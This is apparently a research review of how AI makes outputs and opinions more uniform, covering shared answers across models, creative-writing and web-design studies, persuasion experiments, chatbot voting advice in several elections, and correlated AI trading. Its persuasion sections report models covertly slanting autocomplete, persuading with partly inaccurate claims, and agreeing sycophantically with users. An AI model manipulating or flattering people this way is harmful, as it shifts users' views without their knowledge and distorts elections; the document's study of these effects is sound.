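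Shared training data may explain why different models give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may use similar data or train on text written by other models, but can't check because the companies keep the details secret. Participants in an online discussion, *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, describe how this could work. Somebody publishes a chat in which a model tells a certain joke, later models train on it, and soon they all tell that joke. This is plausible, but nobody in the discussion tested it.

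Parikh tested a simpler idea, that models just repeat common words, and it failed. The top answer was the most frequent word among the answers given in only 14 of 96 categories. If models had picked among those answers in proportion to how often each word appears in ordinary text, the top answers would have averaged 12% of responses, but they averaged 63%. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot" but made up just 4 of 828 vegetable answers. The training data could still be the cause, because how often people write "carrot" differs from how often they give it as an example of a vegetable, and a model could learn the second from the same text.

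Tuning on preferences could turn an answer that raters only slightly favor into the one most people get. Developers commonly maximize the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the starting model. The optimal model multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two metaphors start out equally likely, and raters' preference for the familiar one gives it 0.2 points more reward. With β at 0.1, the odds become e² to 1, and the model uses the familiar metaphor 88% of the time.

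People disagree about such choices. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each example, and found that the models developers use in place of human raters matched human ratings less well where tastes differed. Training on those models' scores could therefore penalize answers that many people like, but the ratings don't show that this is why models give similar answers.

Parikh examined saved versions of openly released models from three training pipelines and found that fine-tuning on example replies moved them furthest toward the common answers. Later stages, including preference tuning, changed little. Parikh also cites work by Liu that attributes the sameness of a single model's replies to preference tuning, but that is a different measure. Two other studies Parikh cites suggest that fine-tuning amplifies answers the model already favored. The most likely explanation is that models learn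 these preferences from their original training text and tuning strengthens them. How much each contributes in the leading commercial models is unknown, because outsiders can't inspect their intermediate versions.

Sampling settings explain less. A common one, top-p, discards unlikely words. At 0.9, the model chooses only from the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. If "oak" alone has a probability of 92%, the model will say it every time. Another setting, temperature, makes the probabilities more or less even. Both settings affect how often a model gives something other than its most likely answer, but neither explains why so many models have the same most likely answer. Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p, a method meant to increase variety, at a high temperature, and 61.2% of pairs still exceeded a similarity of 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues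 reply that min-p may not increase variety, so its failure is little evidence about other remedies, such as changing the prompt.

Sampling accounts for much of the difference between conventional and unusual models. When Parikh made the models give their likeliest answer every time, most of the unusual ones moved toward the common answers, and Phi-4's score fell by 2 bits from 5.30.

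## Does AI use make people's work and choices more alike?

Using AI tends to make people's work somewhat more alike, but the average effect in experiments is small and some ways of using it add variety. People can reject a model's suggestion, rewrite it or mix it with their own ideas, so similar answers from models don't necessarily lead to similar work. Researchers therefore compare the work of people who use AI with that of people who don't.

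### Better stories with less variety

In the best-known comparison, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people in the United Kingdom each wrote an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without being told who had been offered help.

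Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1% and usefulness ratings (roughly, how publishable the story was) by 9.0%. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored low on a separate creativity test. Readers enjoyed their stories up to 22.6% more, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser also used embeddings to compare each story with the average of the others in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea raised similarity by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are larger than they sound, because the scores of people who wrote alone spanned only 8.1 points.

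Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more novel even though those stories were more alike. This is possible because each reader, like someone reviewing AI outputs one at a time, saw too few of the stories to notice the similarity.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each person gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it. Suppose that AI help makes a story worth 8 points more to readers, but that each writer who uses it takes 0.1 points off every story in a group of 100, because readers tire of similar plots. Each writer gains 7.9 points by using AI, whatever the others do. But if all 100 use it, every story gains 8 points and loses 10. The experiment didn't measure any such loss, so it can't show whether the real loss is larger than the gain.

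The design may also have exaggerated the similarity. Everyone who requested an idea on a given topic sent GPT-4 the same prompt, whereas ordinary users would ask for different things. On the other hand, the writers couldn't paste the AI's text into their stories, but ordinary users often can.

### The average across experiments

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small homogenizing effect. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), estimates the effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If the similarity scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen score from the AI group would exceed one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

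The effect was stronger for more constrained tasks. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) contrasts a constrained task, suggesting improvements to public transportation, with an open-ended one, listing uses for a paperclip.

The stage at which people use AI also seems to matter. *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) cites a synthesis of earlier work in which AI help with generating ideas made the results more alike, while AI help with refining people's own ideas largely did not. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants who relied heavily on AI drafts wrote less varied stories. But people who rely heavily on drafts may differ from those who don't, so this finding is weaker evidence than random assignment would give.

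### Whose style people move toward

People can also converge on one group's habits. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favorite food, a celebrity and a festival, and then wrote an email asking their boss for leave. About half saw GPT-4o's suggestions for finishing their sentences as they typed.

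The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. AI moved Indian writing toward the Americans' unassisted style more than it moved American writing toward the Indians'. With AI, Indian essays about Diwali tended to include fewer details of worship and more general remarks about family gatherings and gifts.

Agarwal and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell which country a writer came from. On the emails, which contain few references to food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% without AI to 60% with it. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for about 55% of the writers who used AI, so the classifier lost most of its ability to tell the two countries' writers apart. Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain this, because AI reduced errors by similar amounts for writers from both countries.

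These results are less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. The similarity tests treat every pair of essays as a separate observation, so the 53 people who wrote without AI supply 2,784 pairs, even though each person's essays appear in many of them. AI also had only a weak effect on what people chose to write about. The model's first festival suggestion was always Christmas, but the share of Indians who wrote about it barely changed, from 3 of 24 to 5 of 36.

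When Indian participants had AI suggestions, the variety of vocabulary within each of their essays rose to the same level as the Americans'. So an AI tool can make each text more varied while making the groups harder to tell apart.

### When AI adds variety

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) report the main contrary result in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. They asked 844 people for creative uses of everyday objects, such as a tire or a shoe. Each person first read and ranked some example ideas. In the control condition, all the examples came from people, mostly earlier participants. In the other conditions, either a few or many came from ChatGPT.

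Seeing many AI ideas made people's answers more different from one another but no more creative. In the control condition, answers grew more alike as each person read the previous ones, and seeing many AI ideas appears to have interrupted this.

This result is compatible with the story experiment because Doshi and Hauser's control group wrote alone, while the control group here read one another's ideas. AI may therefore narrow the range of ideas when it replaces independent thought and widen it when it replaces copying from other people. The participants here also read the AI's ideas without asking for help, which is more like scrolling past AI posts on social media than writing an essay with a chatbot. The experiment restarted each chain of answers after 20 people, so it doesn't show whether the added variety would last.

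### Assistants that choose for people

An assistant that books a restaurant or orders groceries affects people's choices more directly. *The Basic B*** Effect*, by Matz, Horton and Goethals, found that a person's choices become less distinct from other people's and less varied over time when language models make them. Matz's explanation, in CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, is that assistants "play it safe" within a user's preferences.

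In an experiment in Salon (2025), a ChatGPT-based assistant was asked to make the next 100 ice cream choices for someone who had picked Nutty Coconut 70% of the time and split the rest evenly among three other flavors. It picked Nutty Coconut every time, which reduced the person's effective number of flavors from about 2.6 to 1.

Each of those picks was the best available guess. If the person's habits stayed the same, always guessing Nutty Coconut would be right 70% of the time, while guessing each flavor as often as the person chose it would be right 52% of the time. A developer that scores an assistant on how often it predicts the user's next choice will therefore reward it for always guessing the user's most frequent choice.

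If everyone had a different favorite, an assistant that played safe by always choosing it would keep people distinct. The loss of distinctiveness that Matz and colleagues report therefore suggests that models also lean toward what is popular with everyone. Users can overrule an assistant, and probably will when they tire of a favorite.

### Websites built with AI

Boussioux and colleagues studied 73 websites that graduate students built, each for a different business. The assignment recommended Lovable, a tool that builds a site from a written description, and the grading rewarded original designs that avoided "generic AI aesthetics". Even so, 21 of the sites, including those of a barber and two IT firms, had much the same layout, with a banner above a grid of uniform cards.

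The researchers estimate that the 73 sites amount to about 12 effective designs. Their main measure, the order-2 Vendi score, is

1 / (average of s²)

where s is the similarity between two sites and the average covers all pairs, including each site paired with itself. Identical sites would score 1, and 73 sites with nothing in common would score 73. But 73 is far too high a null. If every two business websites had a similarity of just 0.2, the score would already be down to about 19. Without comparable sites built by other means, nobody can say how much of the remaining gap is due to AI. Websites were also becoming more alike after 2007, long before these tools existed, partly because designers shared code libraries.

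The students don't seem to have been in a good position to tell how unusual their sites were. Their satisfaction and sense of control had no detectable relationship to it. In recordings of nine students at work, only 3.4% of their spoken judgments were about originality, according to a preliminary count by an AI model.

*Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a regional style at risk. AI tools produced a sparse layout for a Japanese site and described it as a cultural preference, although Japanese web design tends to favor dense pages. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

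### The range of scientific topics

The largest study of research topics, by Hao and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), the study found that scientists who adopted AI published 3.02 times more papers than those who didn't, while the range of topics studied shrank by 4.63%. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) adds that engagement between scientists fell by 22%.

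The likely cause is that machine learning often needs large datasets, which draws researchers toward questions for which such data already exist. This probably differs from the cause in the writing experiments, because the study covers AI methods going back to 1980, and most of them did not suggest ideas to researchers. Scientists who adopt AI may also differ from those who don't in ways that affect both their output and their choice of topic.

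Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had AI research agents produce 219,655 ideas. These ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same areas and closer to the literature the agents started from. Research could narrow in the same way if scientists took their ideas from such agents, but the study doesn't show how much they do.

More capable AI might instead make people's work less alike. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes economic models by Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI encourages routine research by making it cheaper, while sufficiently capable AI leads scientists to pursue more novel work. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) calls the overall evidence on AI and scientific creativity mixed.

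### After people stop, and outside the laboratory

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) followed 61 students, about half of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks on five consecutive days. Those students lost their advantage in creativity without it, but their ideas were still more alike 30 days after the experiment, with an average similarity of 0.39 compared with 0.33 for the others. The two groups had been almost equal at the start.

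This is suggestive, but the last test used a single task, finding uses for a sponge. The study also had no group that spent five days with another source of ideas, such as a book, so the lasting effect may not be specific to AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs across several experiments that the effect lasts, though Dolan notes that few studies tested for this.

Laboratory experiments could overstate or understate how much ordinary AI use makes people's work and choices more alike. Outside the laboratory, people normally bring their own purposes and details, which should add variety, but they also hand over more of the work, which could reduce it. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most experiments have a person write with AI suggestions, while AI increasingly does most of the writing.

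Evidence from outside the laboratory mostly agrees with the experiments. De Rooij and Biskjaer found a small loss of variety in studies of real work, such as essays and artworks from before and after AI tools spread. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) cites falling variation in style on Reddit and in scientific writing. Comparisons over time can't fully separate the effects of AI from those of other changes in the same years.

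Greater output may offset some of the loss. Boussioux and colleagues cite a study of an art platform in which the average AI-assisted piece was less novel, but creators made so many more pieces that they contributed more novel work in total.

### When variety matters

Variety matters most when people are searching for something and one success is enough. Suppose 100 research teams each have a 1% chance of solving a problem, and they all try different approaches. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Now suppose AI doubles each team's chance to 2%, but the teams cluster into 20 groups of five, and the teams in each group try the same approach and succeed or fail together. The expected number of successful teams doubles from one to two, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 33%.

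If the 100 teams were filling in tax returns instead, the doubling would have no downside, because each return has to be correct and nobody benefits from a new approach. Shared formats and conventions also save readers effort. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation* suggests AI may suit organizations that mainly want to raise the average quality of routine creative work.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players in which feedback from AI analysis tools improved their play but reduced the variety of their openings. If the abandoned openings were bad, the players were learning to avoid them, though spectators may still have preferred the variety.

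Variety also provides resilience. If thousands of websites use the same AI-written component, a security flaw in it exposes all of them at once, even if the component is otherwise good.

The loss of a minority style is a different kind of harm, and overall measures of variety can barely change when it happens. If 98% of writers use one style and 2% use another, the effective number of styles is 1.10. If the smaller style disappears, the number falls only to 1, although the people who wrote that way have lost something that mattered to them. Their readers may lose information too. A study reported by Nature Asia (2026) suggests that AI-assisted writing could make language-based assessments less reliable in mental healthcare and recruitment.

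Some writers will want that. An Indian job applicant may be glad of a tool that hides where they come from if the recruiter would otherwise mark them down for it, but the same tool serves them badly when they are describing Diwali to their grandchildren.

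## Can small nudges shift the opinions of a population?

Slanted AI text can shift people's opinions without their noticing, but the largest shifts occurred in experiments where researchers told a model to persuade. Ordinary answers probably move each user much less. As in Rose's point about disease, a small shift can still matter if it reaches enough people, provided it moves most of them the same way.

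### Three ways opinion can change

An assistant could move a population's average opinion, make opinions more uniform, or divide people further. Discussions of AI and politics often fail to distinguish these outcomes, though measuring each one requires a different statistic. Suppose people rate their support for a new tax from 0 to 100, and the population has two camps of equal size with average ratings of 30 and 70.

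| What the assistant does | Average | Spread (standard deviation) | Gap between camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | unchanged | 40 |
| Adds 2 points to everyone's support | 52 | unchanged | 40 |
| Moves everyone 5% of the way to 60 | 50.5 | 5% smaller | 38 |
| Moves everyone 5% further from 50 | 50 | 5% larger | 42 |

The last row could happen if an assistant agreed with each user and so strengthened the view they already held. A pollster who looked only at the average would see no change. The spread can mislead too, because the camps may move apart while each becomes more uniform, and the two changes can cancel out. All of these statistics need a comparison with people who didn't use the assistant, since support for a tax changes for many other reasons.

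### Suggestions during writing

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while the others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which had secretly been instructed to argue for one side.

In a survey after the writing task, 45% of people who had used the favorable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favorable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted it by 0.19 in the other direction. Few participants noticed the slant, with 10% of those who shared the model's view and 30% of those who didn't finding its suggestions unbalanced.

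Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, so the slant was strong. The experiment shows that people can overlook a heavy bias, but it doesn't show what a slight one would do.

Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues later ran two similar experiments, with over 2,500 people in total, on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, or about an eighth of the scale's range. Roughly three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift, according to Scientific American.

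Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. A provider that checked only the finished essays would find no AI-suggested text in theirs. Suggestions that appeared as people wrote also changed opinions more than a fixed list of the same arguments did, so a reviewer who read only the arguments would underestimate the suggestions' effect.

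### Models told to persuade

Two studies published in December 2025 tested open persuasion, which the EU's code of practice for AI providers covers under the risk of harmful manipulation. The larger one, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average.

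Models told only to be persuasive moved people's agreement with a statement by 8.3 points out of 100, relative to a control group. Telling the models to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 15.9 points. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original shift.

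Tailoring the arguments to each person added only 0.43 points. A single response policy could therefore shift opinions across a large population without any information about the people in it.

In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of the models' factual claims were inaccurate, so a fact-checker could have failed some of these conversations. But the models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from false claims, because telling one model to make up information did not significantly increase its effect. A model that made only true claims could presumably still change many minds, and all of its replies would pass a fact-check.

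In the *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the model's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained after a month. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the shift was more than 10 points. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, people in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118) moved roughly 10 points toward a candidate they had initially opposed. The effect in the US presidential race was probably smaller partly because most people had already made up their minds about Harris and Trump.

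The models mainly changed the opinions of people who disagreed with them. An assistant that argued for one side would therefore probably both shift average opinion and narrow the gap between the two sides, as in the third row of the table.

Newer models are probably at least as capable of this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with competitive debaters, including four world champions, and the AI was more persuasive.

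### The Dutch voting test

Assistants can also affect an election by recommending parties, without arguing for a position on any issue. Before the Dutch general election of October 29, 2025, the country's data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. It gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, *Fact check*, 2025). It then compared the answers with those of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established websites that match voters' views to party positions.

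In its announcement *AP warns* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that the chatbots chose either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the figure was above 80%. Other large parties, such as the centrist D66 and the conservative-liberal VVD, came first much less often. The chatbots almost never chose the Christian Democratic CDA or the farmers' party BBB, even for profiles that matched those parties exactly.

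Each party had the same number of profiles, so accurate recommendations would have been split about equally among the parties. With a dozen or more parties, any two would then have received at most about 17%. Real voters don't divide evenly among parties, but the two favored parties together still won only 29% of the vote.

Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, said that one party on each side "sucked up all the votes" in its corner. Many of these recommendations would look plausible to a reviewer, since the largest left-wing party is a sensible suggestion for a left-wing voter. Others were plainly wrong. If a profile matches the BBB exactly, a reviewer with the party programs should fail any other answer. The test therefore captures both ordinary errors and a harm that is visible only in the totals. The harm is easiest to see with voters who fit two parties equally well. Either recommendation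 is fine for any one of them, but if the chatbot names the larger party every time, the smaller party loses all of these voters.

DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the PVV received 30% of the recommendations and GroenLinks-PvdA 25%. A test for left-right lean might have missed the problem, because the two sides nearly balanced while the center and the smaller parties were disadvantaged.

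Chatbots didn't decide the election on their own. The PVV lost 11 seats and GroenLinks-PvdA lost 5, while the CDA, which the chatbots hardly ever recommended, gained 13. But D66 beat the PVV by only about 0.3% of the vote, so even a small influence could have changed which party came first.

### Elections in 2026

Researchers found that models' recommendations were similarly concentrated in other countries. In Denmark, they created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a questionnaire and asked models from several companies to recommend a party for each. The models chose the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, and some never gave Venstre or the Conservatives as a first choice, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

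Before Japan's February election, five models from three companies overwhelmingly directed left-leaning voters to the Communist Party. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) attributes this to the sources the models could access. If so, a party could gain recommendations by making its material easier for AI to read, without persuading voters directly. Rival assistants would offer little protection, because they can depend on the same accessible sources.

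The Dutch authority ran a second test before the 2026 municipal elections, where local parties matter a great deal. Fewer than 1% of the recommendations from five chatbots named a specific local party, according to Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a post on a company blog.

Elsewhere, assistants mostly declined to recommend a party or candidate. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to express a preference. In Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 users asked ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts before the American midterms, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. But Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026)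 reports that NPR tested five chatbots before the same election and four produced lists of candidates when pushed.

Refusing to name a party prevents the kind of lopsided total that the Dutch authority found, but it does not reduce slant in the rest of the answer.

### A preference for existing policy

Assistants can also have a bias that doesn't match any party's, such as favoring existing policy. Wynes, Shah and Milardović of the University of Waterloo gave chatbots a question from a political staffer about a proposal to pause wind turbines during bird migration, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against the pause. When the pause was already policy and the staffer asked whether to repeal it, the same chatbot said to keep it.

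ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) tested six chatbots on 24 policy scenarios, varying the size of the trade-off in each from 1% to 100%. It presented each version once as a new policy and once as an existing one, which produced 28,800 responses. The chatbots supported the policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. The choice of chatbot accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so switching to a competitor would have done little to avoid this bias.

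Some preference for existing policy is reasonable, since changing a law takes effort and people may have made plans around it. Either answer about the turbines would also pass review. But if the staff of many legislators relied on advice with this preference, laws of every kind would become harder to change. An audit that scored answers on a left-right scale could miss the preference entirely, because it favors whichever side set the current policy.

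The finding is about what chatbots advise, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone follows the advice. They also found no strong sign of the pattern in recommendations about recipes or home heating.

### Assistants that agree with everyone

An assistant that agrees with each user could push users' opinions further apart. *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested five chatbots on 333 opinions adapted from tweets about subjects such as abortion and climate change. On average, the chatbots agreed 3.02 times as often as they disagreed, with ratios ranging from 1.63 to 6.22. Some of the models were already old and small when they were tested.

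The midterm audit found a subtler version of this in ChatGPT. Participants asked the same questions both with and without the assistant's memory of past conversations, and two AI judges rated the partisan slant of each answer. With memory on, the answers shifted 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. The Algorithms+Elections Project calls these results preliminary and attributes the difference mainly to what the answers emphasized. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans got shifts of the same size, the shifts would cancel out, and a test that averaged over all accounts would not detect them.

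There is good evidence so far that assistants tend to agree with users, but the idea that this makes a population more divided remains mostly conjecture. In the American part of Lin and colleagues' experiment, talking to a model that supported the participant's own candidate had little effect, though some of those participants may already have been near the top of the scale, with little room to move. Agreement might also keep people apart without making anyone more extreme, if it replaces sources that would have challenged them.

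### From points to votes

Suppose 50 million people vote, 30% of them use an assistant for political information, and it shifts those people by 2 points in the same direction. If this means that 2 in every 100 change their vote, the effect is

50,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.02 = 300,000 votes

In a race between two candidates, each switched vote changes the margin by two, so the margin would move by 600,000.

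The calculation is weakest where it converts points to votes. The experiments measured ratings on a scale, and a person whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 22 will still vote for the other one. Only people within 2 points of changing sides will switch. If voters were spread evenly from 0 to 100, 2% of them would switch and the calculation would hold. In a polarized electorate, far fewer people are near the middle. This is consistent with the Science News report that the models seldom changed how people planned to vote.

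Further discounts reduce the total quickly.

| Assumption | Multiply by | Votes left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | | 300,000 |
| 10% of voters ask an assistant, instead of 30% | 1/3 | 100,000 |
| 40% of the shift survives for a month | 0.4 | 40,000 |
| Half as many voters as assumed are close to switching | 0.5 | 20,000 |
| Other sources cancel half of the effect | 0.5 | 10,000 |
| Ordinary answers have a fifth of the effect of deliberate persuasion | 0.2 | 2,000 |

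Some evidence supports the first two discounts. In an October 2025 Dutch survey by the research program AlgoSoc, about one person in ten was likely to ask AI for voting advice, and 77% were unlikely to. The exposure figure is still uncertain, because the share of adults who have used AI for election information ranges from 8% to 40% in American surveys, depending on the question. The survival rate comes from Hackenburg and colleagues.

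The last three discounts, which are guesses, reduce the estimate from 40,000 votes to 2,000, or one voter in 25,000. Naaman has said that to flip an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania", but if the effect were 40,000 votes nationwide, only a small part of them would be in any one state.

### Will the effects stay small?

There are good reasons to expect small effects in practice. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that long conversations full of information change minds best, but that people may not sit through many of them outside a paid study. Vargiu and Nai add that voters hear many competing messages and can ignore any source. They put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, even though campaigns try hard to persuade.

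However, people can receive a slanted political argument without seeking one out. The writing experiments changed the views of people who were only trying to finish an essay. Many people also see AI text without opening a chatbot, and 65% of Americans say they see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes.

Advertising is also an imperfect comparison, because rival campaigns both buy advertisements and much of their effect presumably cancels out. When most assistants share a lean, no equally large influence offsets it, and nobody pays to counter it because hardly anyone knows it exists.

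Repetition could offset some of the decay. If 40% of a shift survives for a month, and it fades at a steady rate, then about 80% survives from one week to the next. For a user who receives the same small push s every week, the total approaches

s + 0.8s + 0.8²s + … = s/(1 − 0.8) = 5s

The total shift from a weekly push of 0.1 points would therefore level off at half a point. This assumes that repeated pushes add up in full, although people might stop responding to an argument they have heard before. But some of the shift may never fade, in which case the total would keep growing. With a single follow-up after a month, researchers can't tell whether the shift fades steadily or drops quickly and then stays at a lower level.

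The skeptics are probably right about presidential races, where most voters have firm opinions and plenty of other sources. Their case is weaker for ballot measures and local elections. The Massachusetts experiment produced a shift several times larger than the one for Harris and Trump, and a voter who asks about a municipal candidate may have read nothing else about the race.

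## What happens when many people act on the same advice?

Advice that is good for one person can turn bad when many people follow it at once, because road space, appointments and buyers are limited. In the example of the two clinics, each patient either got a place or didn't. On roads and in markets, results get gradually worse as more people follow the advice, and in markets one wave of selling can also set off another.

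### Route guidance

Suppose an accident slows a highway so that the trip takes 40 minutes, even if some drivers take another route. A side road takes 20 minutes, plus one minute for every 100 drivers who use it. A navigation app gives the first driver good advice by suggesting the side road, which saves almost 20 minutes.

| Drivers on the side road | Minutes it takes | Total minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
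| 500 | 25 | 7,500 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 50 | −30,000 |

An app that always picks the faster road will keep sending drivers to the side road until 2,000 are on it and both routes take 40 minutes. Every driver gets correct advice, but nobody arrives earlier than they would have without the app. If its traffic data are a few minutes old, the app may send 3,000 drivers there. Total travel time is lowest with 1,000 drivers on the side road, but to stop at that number, the app has to tell the next driver to stay on the slower road.

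In 1991 the transportation researchers Moshe Ben-Akiva, André de Palma and Isam Kaysi warned that drivers with the same information might all crowd onto the same alternative route. The extra traffic also harms people who live along that route. In 2018 Leonia, New Jersey, closed dozens of streets to nonresidents at rush hour because apps were sending commuters through town on their way to the George Washington Bridge.

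Traffic jams partly correct themselves, since a good navigation app detects the delay and sends the next drivers elsewhere. A falling share price also attracts some bargain hunters, but it can prompt other investors to sell.

### Selling into a falling market

In a liquid market, where people can trade a lot without moving the price much, one client who sells on an adviser's recommendation has no noticeable effect. If a million clients sell on the same day, the price has to fall until enough buyers appear, and investors who follow a rule of selling after a loss then sell too.

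Portfolio insurance was such a rule. Suppose a client has $100 and never wants to have less than $80. Under one version of the rule, the client invests three times the $20 cushion, or $60, in stocks. If stocks fall by 10%, the client has $94 and the cushion shrinks to $14, so the rule allows only $42 in stocks. The client still holds $54 in stocks and therefore sells $12 worth.

By October 1987, portfolio insurance formulas managed $60–90 billion of American stocks, according to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026). On October 19, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall portfolio insurance caused, but investors selling under it were certainly a large part of the market that day.

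The arithmetic shows why the number of followers matters. If the sales that follow a price fall push the price down by a further fraction κ of that fall, and those losses trigger more sales in turn, the total fall is the original one multiplied by

1 + κ + κ² + … = 1/(1 − κ)

The fall doubles when κ is 0.5 and is five times as large when κ is 0.8. κ is practically zero for a single insured investor, but it grows with the share of the market that follows the rule, so a rule that is prudent for each client can be dangerous for all of them when they follow it together.

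In the second precedent, from August 2007, several quantitative funds, which choose stocks by statistical formula, held similar positions. When some sold, the others lost money and had to sell too. These funds typically bet on some stocks and against others, so the damage was concentrated in the stocks they had in common, whereas the 1987 crash hit the whole market.

### Do AI traders act alike?

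Language models give similar answers to many open-ended questions, but that doesn't show that they would trade alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between a stock's price and its underlying value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views.

The researchers averaged five answers from each model to each scenario. They then removed the part of each model's trading that was a simple response to the price gap, since those trades push the price toward the right level. Finally, they checked whether the remaining parts were correlated across the 21 pairs of models.

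They were, and more strongly in pairs of more capable models. Capability and having the same provider together accounted for 48% or 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on the measure of capability. Having the same provider made no significant difference by itself, so a market whose traders buy from several AI companies may be little safer than one that depends on a single company.

The remaining part had a variance of 0.021 for one model, and averaging over more models could not reduce it below 0.010. By the earlier formula for correlated choices, even a very large number of such traders would be equivalent to only about two independent ones.

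These results have several limitations. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the significance tests overstate the evidence. GPT-5.4 nano is near the bottom on one capability measure and near the top on the other. Most of the models were small, so the trend may not continue among the strongest ones. Averaging five answers also removes some of the randomness that would make real orders differ.

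Rising correlation alone is also not enough to support the title's claim that better models can create riskier systems. The floor is the correlation multiplied by the variance, and better models may have less variance. If the correlation rose from 0.3 to 0.5 while the variance fell from 0.030 to 0.015, the floor would drop from 0.009 to 0.0075. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that capability can affect both quantities, but their panel results establish only the rise in correlation.

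### Accurate and misleading information

Correlated trading is useful when the traders are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in one stock, whose underlying value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Some traders were language models that received a slightly noisy estimate of this value, and the others bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the underlying value when more of the traders were models.

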